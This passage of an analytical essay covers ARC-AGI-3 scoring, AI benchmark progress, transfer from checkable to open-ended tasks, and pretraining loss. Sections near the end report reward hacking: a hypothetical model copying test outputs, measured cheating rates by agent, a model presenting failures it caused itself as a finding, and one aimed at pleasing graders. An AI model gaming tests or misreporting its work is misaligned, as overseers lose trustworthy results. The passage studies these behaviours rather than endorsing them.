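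In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The top left of the screen shows a target picture. The player has to discover that the container's position determines which side gets painted, and that the aim is to reproduce the target. Eight of the 11 members of the public who tried the game finished it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

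### Hidden games and counted actions

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation keeps 55 hidden to test commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition, and the hidden games mostly work differently from the public ones. The designers also compared new games with earlier ones. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

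An early experiment shows why the foundation wanted hidden games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, software that manages what a model sees and remembers. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another public game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The designers count actions to penalize brute-force search. A system that tries everything may eventually find a solution, but it uses many more actions than a person who has understood the game. The designers also ran up to a million random moves on each game and required that these moves beat no level after the introductory one.

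Reasoning steps and calls to outside tools, however, do not count as actions unless they change the game. A system that has worked out the rules can therefore consider a thousand plans and reject 999 of them, and only the moves in the plan it carries out will count. The action count penalises trial and error in the game itself but does not limit search in a model of the game.

### Scoring a level

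The score for a level compares the agent's actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's count and no level could score more than 100%. In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. One lucky human run could no longer set the standard, and a single weak level no longer put 100% out of reach for a player who did better than the baseline everywhere else. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 16 actions and the median player in 20:

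| Agent's actions | Score under the March rules | Score under the April rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 25 | 41% | 64% |
| 40 | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 4% |

Taken literally, the printed formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The test stops at the last row because the foundation cuts off an agent at five times the human median to save money. The rule change added only about half a percentage point to scores.

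Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes only the first three can't get more than 40%.

When the foundation says that people score 100%, it means that at least two people finished each game. Players finished the game in 145 (42%) of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games. The human baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

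### The first two versions

The winning entry in the first ARC contest, in 2020, scored about 20%. It used brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations for a program that reproduced the examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Making language models bigger did not close this gap alone. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's examples before solving it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which write out long chains of thought before answering, brought another large improvement at the end of that year.

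ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by December 2025 using GPT-5.2. A year later, four competition teams passed 85% on the hidden set, and the best scored 91.25%.

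The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on ARC data. While solving puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colour 3 to green and colour 6 to magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor which number stood for which colour. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how developers could go further by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. With millions of puzzles, this generate-and-select loop could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few test puzzles would still be unfamiliar.

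With specialised training, even a small model can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model on ARC data, with no general pretraining, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing took just over four hours on one processor. On ARC-AGI-2, the model solved about 17%. Cognizant had first tried to train a score to guide an evolutionary search toward the right grid. That worked less well than it had hoped, and the model built to supply candidates was more useful than the search.

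Evolutionary search has done somewhat better in other work. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used evolution, without any neural network, to find short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. People had supplied some of the knowledge that makes good programs easier to find, in the form of built-in pattern detectors.

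### From below 1% to 100%

Before ARC-AGI-3 fully opened, the foundation ran a trial competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as it could to increase its chance of finding a solution. In March 2026 the foundation tested general-purpose language models on the 55 hidden games it keeps for commercial models, and all scored below 1%.

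The scores then rose very quickly:

| When (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

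The July score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. The same report gives 72.56% as the winning score in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Systems in that competition have to run without internet access, and the winners publish their code.

The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

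OpenAI itself first published results of this kind, for GPT-5.6 Sol. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if companies report the settings and the cost, but he rules out software made for the benchmark. This distinction seems reasonable, since the people in the human study kept their train of thought from one move to the next.

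Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning improved its ARC-AGI-3 score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results at six levels of reasoning effort. Under the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every level.

At the highest effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to continue to need fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

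Despite its advantage, Astra was more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's idea of efficiency could include computing, time and risk as well as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions.

### How Astra played, and how earlier models failed

Astra wrote compact rules for each game in its own shorthand. In one game with parts that lengthen and rotate, it recorded each part's current length, the coordinates of the control that operated it, and the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other models had also written notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

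In a separate test, Astra could also run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared those predictions with what appeared on the screen. The people in the human study had no such tools, so this test measures the model and its software together.

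Earlier models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning in them. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that a key rotated the container and had seen the paint by its sixth. It never connected the two, and it scored zero.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, repeatedly misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and used up actions testing rules that didn't apply. In a game about mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect correctly but kept generating other theories instead of acting on the correct one.

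Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to beat anyway. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model never recovered. Later levels exist partly to catch such misunderstandings. Testing only the first level would have overstated what the model understood, which is the risk described in premise 3.

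### What people make of the scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation kept to that view in September, when it called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming that the model had general intelligence. Unlike most real problems, ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

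The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The 2025 forum post about o3 took the same position on ARC-AGI-2 while scores were still very low, which suggests that this was not a case of moving the goalposts. The post argued that failing the test showed a system lacked general intelligence, but that passing would not be enough to show it had it. This is possible if the test measures something necessary for general intelligence but far from sufficient.

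Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic notes, having argued for years that AI needed something like them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of trouble on open-ended, real-world tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But office work also takes knowledge and judgment that the games deliberately leave out, so a model could fail at office work and still be good at learning unfamiliar rules.

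A more sceptical explanation is that Astra had been trained on similar games. The technical paper, written before Astra existed, warned that a developer could generate large numbers of lookalike games and train a model on them. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but gives less protection against training on games of the same type. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the earlier puzzles, though its analysis of Astra does not make that claim.

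Even if OpenAI did train on lookalikes, Astra did more than recall memorised answers. The hidden games have unfamiliar mechanics, and Astra worked them out in fewer moves than most players who succeeded. With such training, it would resemble the DeepMind agents that trained on many generated games and could then learn new tasks quickly within the world they had practised in. By Chollet's definition, the same performance would still show less intelligence with this practice than without it. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't reflect that difference because it counts only experience within each game. People also bring earlier experience to the games, from a lifetime of handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games.

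### How much of this was search?

Marcus complained on the day of Astra's release that little was known about how it worked. ARC Prize's analysis describes how the model played but not how OpenAI trained it. These sources therefore don't show how much of its performance came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or any practice on games.

The answer matters for premise 2. If Astra learned to explore and infer goals by training on other kinds of task, nobody had to break those abilities into parts and score them. If it practised on thousands of games, each with a win condition that a program could check, its success looks more like AlphaZero's. That would be impressive, but it would mainly show that a loop can produce quick learning on a type of task that developers know how to generate and score.

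Blind trial and error did poorly in the games, as premise 4 implies. ARC Prize reports that brute-force methods still need far more actions than people, whereas the latest models play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped the rules. Astra used its coding tools to write its own search programs, and search worked once it had a model of the game that it could use to look ahead. AlphaZero's developers supplied the rules for its search, while Astra had to infer them from the screen.

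Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is supposed to test invention, using tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Its designers will have to find a way to recognise good ideas that they have not had themselves, since they cannot rely on a clear winning condition as in a game.

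## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks without tests

No program can check whether someone has invented something worthwhile, run a business well or given a patient good advice. AI companies are training their models on tasks that programs can check, betting that the skills will carry over to uncheckable tasks like these. Researchers call improvement on untrained tasks "transfer". With enough transfer, nobody would need to divide reasoning into parts and score each one, so premise 2 would fail in practice.

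### The bet on many checkable tasks

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, describes the plan in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Companies build thousands of environments, such as a software project with a missing feature, and have models attempt millions of checkable tasks in them. Long tasks full of errors and ambiguity should teach a model to keep making progress on any problem.

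The industry has moved quickly toward reinforcement learning. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Supporters of the bet point out that larger models trained with more computing overcame many problems in language processing that researchers once considered fundamental. They also answer the complaint that training is wasteful. Patel estimates that models need about a million times as much experience as people, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Users care more about how quickly the model learns within a conversation, which has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become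 useful, a future model might keep six months of work in its context, the text it can consult while answering.

The bet is a large-scale version of the main objection to premise 2. AutoML-Zero's hundred tasks and XLand's simulated world showed that varied training can produce a more general skill than any that was scored directly, but in both cases the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks. The companies need skills to carry over much further, for example from fixing software to managing a sales team.

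### Tasks that a model can repeat

Patel objects that a training task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can make a thousand copies of a software project and have an agent attempt the same feature in each. Because every attempt starts from the same point, comparing them shows which actions worked.

Patel's main example is computer use, such as ordering a product online. The result is easy to check, yet progress had been slower than in programming. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of work. Patel acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, and expects faster progress once models can build the copies themselves. OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for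 GPT-5.6 Sol, with the time per task falling from about 75 minutes to about 40.

Running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected is much harder to repeat. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same election with one speech changed. If a new strategy raised a company's chance of success from 10% to 12%, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 4,000 trials of each strategy. A founder might get three or four attempts in a lifetime, although a simulator could run the trials in parallel.

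This is a second reason to accept premise 4. Even with unlimited computing, a loop can run out of trials because so few are possible in the real world. It would then have to learn much more from each trial, as people do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida must complete with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled.

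Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a company selling training data, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that even when an expert has done a job well, it is hard to tell whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse. Ho concludes that companies will have to spend over $100 billion on data for particular fields. Ho's company would benefit from that spending, but the difficulty of comparing approaches is real.

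Supporters can reply that a model does not need to practise running businesses if its other skills transfer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time each month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The model did a lot of competent, open-ended work from one instruction. But it would take a year to find out whether the business made $20,000, and one success or failure would be little evidence of which decisions mattered.

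### Experiments on transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not show similar gains in the other areas.

Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects. Versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities, and their internal activity and choice of words changed much more than those of the reinforcement-learning versions. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, imitation taught small models new mathematics better than reinforcement learning did. A method that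 adds more skill in one subject can therefore also do more damage to a model's abilities in others.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas to train models. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other areas, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables only when the training included problems of the same kind. Averaged over 17 tests, models trained on all six areas beat the best comparable open models by 7.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 32 billion.

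The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles or tables. On this account, reinforcement learning in one area helps a model use knowledge it already has in another. That explanation is moderately encouraging for law or business, which people write about constantly, but less so for skills that people rarely write down. The study tested only transfer between subjects with checkable answers.

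Researchers who developed a training method called START (separated thinking and response training) gave reasoning written by trained models to other models of varying ability and measured how much it improved their answers. The reasoning helped much less on general questions, which have no single right answer, than on checkable ones. The researchers suspect that checkable problems require a sound chain of logic, while answers to general questions can score well through shortcuts. They concluded that models still need direct training on general questions.

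Evidence from larger models is less controlled. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress around when companies began using much more reinforcement learning. It found one on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The result is consistent with limited transfer, but one benchmark could be an exception for other reasons.

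Robotics provides a more favourable example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It adds that the model got better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Controlling a robot is very different from writing software, but the training may have included similar tasks, and a simulator can usually check whether a robot has succeeded. The result is therefore better evidence of breadth than of transfer to work without tests.

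### Mathematical proofs and professional work

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier that month, the company had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems.

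The best models were still failing at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an October test in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to a person's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In Hong's similar comparison in November, no model met Epoch's standard for employees.

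The models did better when a task was clearly defined. In one open-ended task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. An automatic test that checked only whether the experiment ran or the chart contained the right numbers could easily miss both mistakes.

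In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

Figures from inside AI companies offer some support. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. On real work, adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, the limit was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. At OpenAI, the limit on real tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends had predicted.

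Part of this difference arises because the benchmark used the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the estimates by ten would still leave them three or four times too long. The comparison also does not isolate tasks without tests, because much of the work at these companies is programming. The difference may reflect messy instructions and unfamiliar projects more than whether a program can check the result.

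The best evidence against a growing gap comes from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. People compare each result with a professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch also had to drop a basic chart-making task from its own tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

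The newer agents on the freelance test had better supporting software, so better models do not explain the whole gain. The rise could also come from training directly on design work scored by people or rubrics, which would not count as transfer. And an agent that fails 84% of projects is still far from replacing freelancers. But the sixfold rise in the success rate does show that agents have improved at open-ended work.

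Whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing depends partly on the scale. A rise from 90% to 100% on a mathematics test is smaller than a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance work, so the gap in scores shrinks. But the mathematics score can't go above 100%, even if the model later proves a famous conjecture. The available figures show that performance on open-ended work is improving but remains well behind, and they do not put the two kinds of work on a common scale.

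### How imperfect tests teach cheating

A gap in a test can reward cheating during a model's training, just as one rewarded the scheduling program that skipped 297 transactions. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might find the ten test lists in a file and copy the correct outputs into its program.

Hard tasks make this problem worse. Imagine that a model finds such a trick in 1% of its attempts, whatever the task, and otherwise tries to solve the problem honestly:

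| Attempts that succeed honestly | Attempts that use the trick | Share of rewarded attempts that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

On the easy task, nearly all the reward goes to real solutions, but on the hardest one the model mostly learns to look for tricks. Developers need harder tasks as models improve, and the tests for those tasks are often more complicated and so more likely to have gaps. A habit of looking for tricks may transfer to new tasks, as a useful habit can.

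Gray Swan, an AI security company, published rates of cheating by AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tested the agents in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and two models from Google differ nearly eightfold. Training on checkable tasks therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The figures do not show where the agents learned to cheat, or what the developers of the models that cheated less did differently.

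A model that rarely cheats may still not be trying to do what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but it is the weakness we would expect from premise 1 if graders rewarded impressive results more reliably than useful ones.

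*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to the supply of training tasks. Models can already invent their own tasks and environments, but a new task is useless for training unless something can evaluate the result. If the model, its tasks and its evaluator all change together, they can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stops improving or gets worse. Generating millions more tasks would then raise the model's score from its own evaluator without giving it broader skills.

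### How much progress came from search

Recent models may get much of their breadth from pretraining, which follows a gradient rather than trying out candidates. In that case, their success would be weak evidence of what generate-and-select loops can achieve.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its pretrained models predict text they have not seen, in this case from the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

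$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\left(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n\right)$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ is the probability for the second, and so on for n tokens. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a model that has read "I really like" does better on this measure if it gives a high probability to the next word, "chocolate". Lower values of L are better. Converting L back to a probability gives the model's typical confidence in the right token, as a geometric mean:

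| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Middle of the range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.69 | 50% |

The effect of these small differences multiplies with each token, so lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times as probable under the model.

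Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

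In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that its models' intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, which trains a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mostly harness the result. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, but it got groundbreaking results only after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That timing supports Pachocki's view, though the newer model may have differed in other ways.

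The earlier part of the same record supports the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

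The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a rough measure of that progress. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5.2 scored 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, according to Mowshowitz, but scored 138 and 159. The best scores rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

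DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because V3 and R1 started from the same pretrained model. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 a month later. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, a gain of nearly 7 points would have taken more than a year. Reinforcement learning does not explain all of the gain, because some of it came from R1's longer answers and some may have come from the worked examples in its training.

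These comparisons have several weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch may have hidden some improvement. The company also used little test data, and Toby Ord suspects that its method of measuring loss produced the shape of the curve. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists further limits that OpenAI acknowledges, including that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss.

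The index may also overstate how much later training contributes to breadth. It consists of benchmarks, which tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and these are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. A 27-point gain on the index therefore does not establish an equal gain in business judgment or graphic design.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. This fits the transfer experiments, in which reinforcement learning carried over best to subjects that pretraining had covered well. On this account, neither pretraining nor later training alone explains the breadth of current models. The stages have also begun to influence each other, since OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

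### Sutton, Silver and Schulman on what is missing

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent roughly a quarter of what intelligence requires. He thinks the largest missing piece is learning that continues throughout a system's life. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. They call training on synthetic data a big mistake and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

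Sutton therefore opposes the companies' bet but supports trial and error. If the world is too complicated to simulate, adding more simulated tasks will always leave something out, whereas an agent that keeps learning can adjust when it meets something new. Patel makes a similar point about waste, estimating that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve customers and that the models learn almost nothing from that work, even though it shows what organisations need and where the models go wrong.

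David Silver, who was first author on *Reward is enough*, is more optimistic about reward itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that agents learn over long periods from rewards based on real measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. This would extend training to tasks for which nobody can write an answer key. An agent could still game these rewards, for example by choosing easier exams to raise exam results, and some outcomes would still take years to arrive.

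John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that each new model catches up with people in some areas but is then held back by its weakest ones, including poor judgment and an inability to check its own work well enough. Schulman expects users to keep being amazed by each new model and then finding it dumb after about a month, and says it is hard to predict how many times this will happen. Beren Millidge, who develops open models at Zyphra, describes a possible future in which AI excels at everything people can benchmark but never closes the gap between benchmarks and reality. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.
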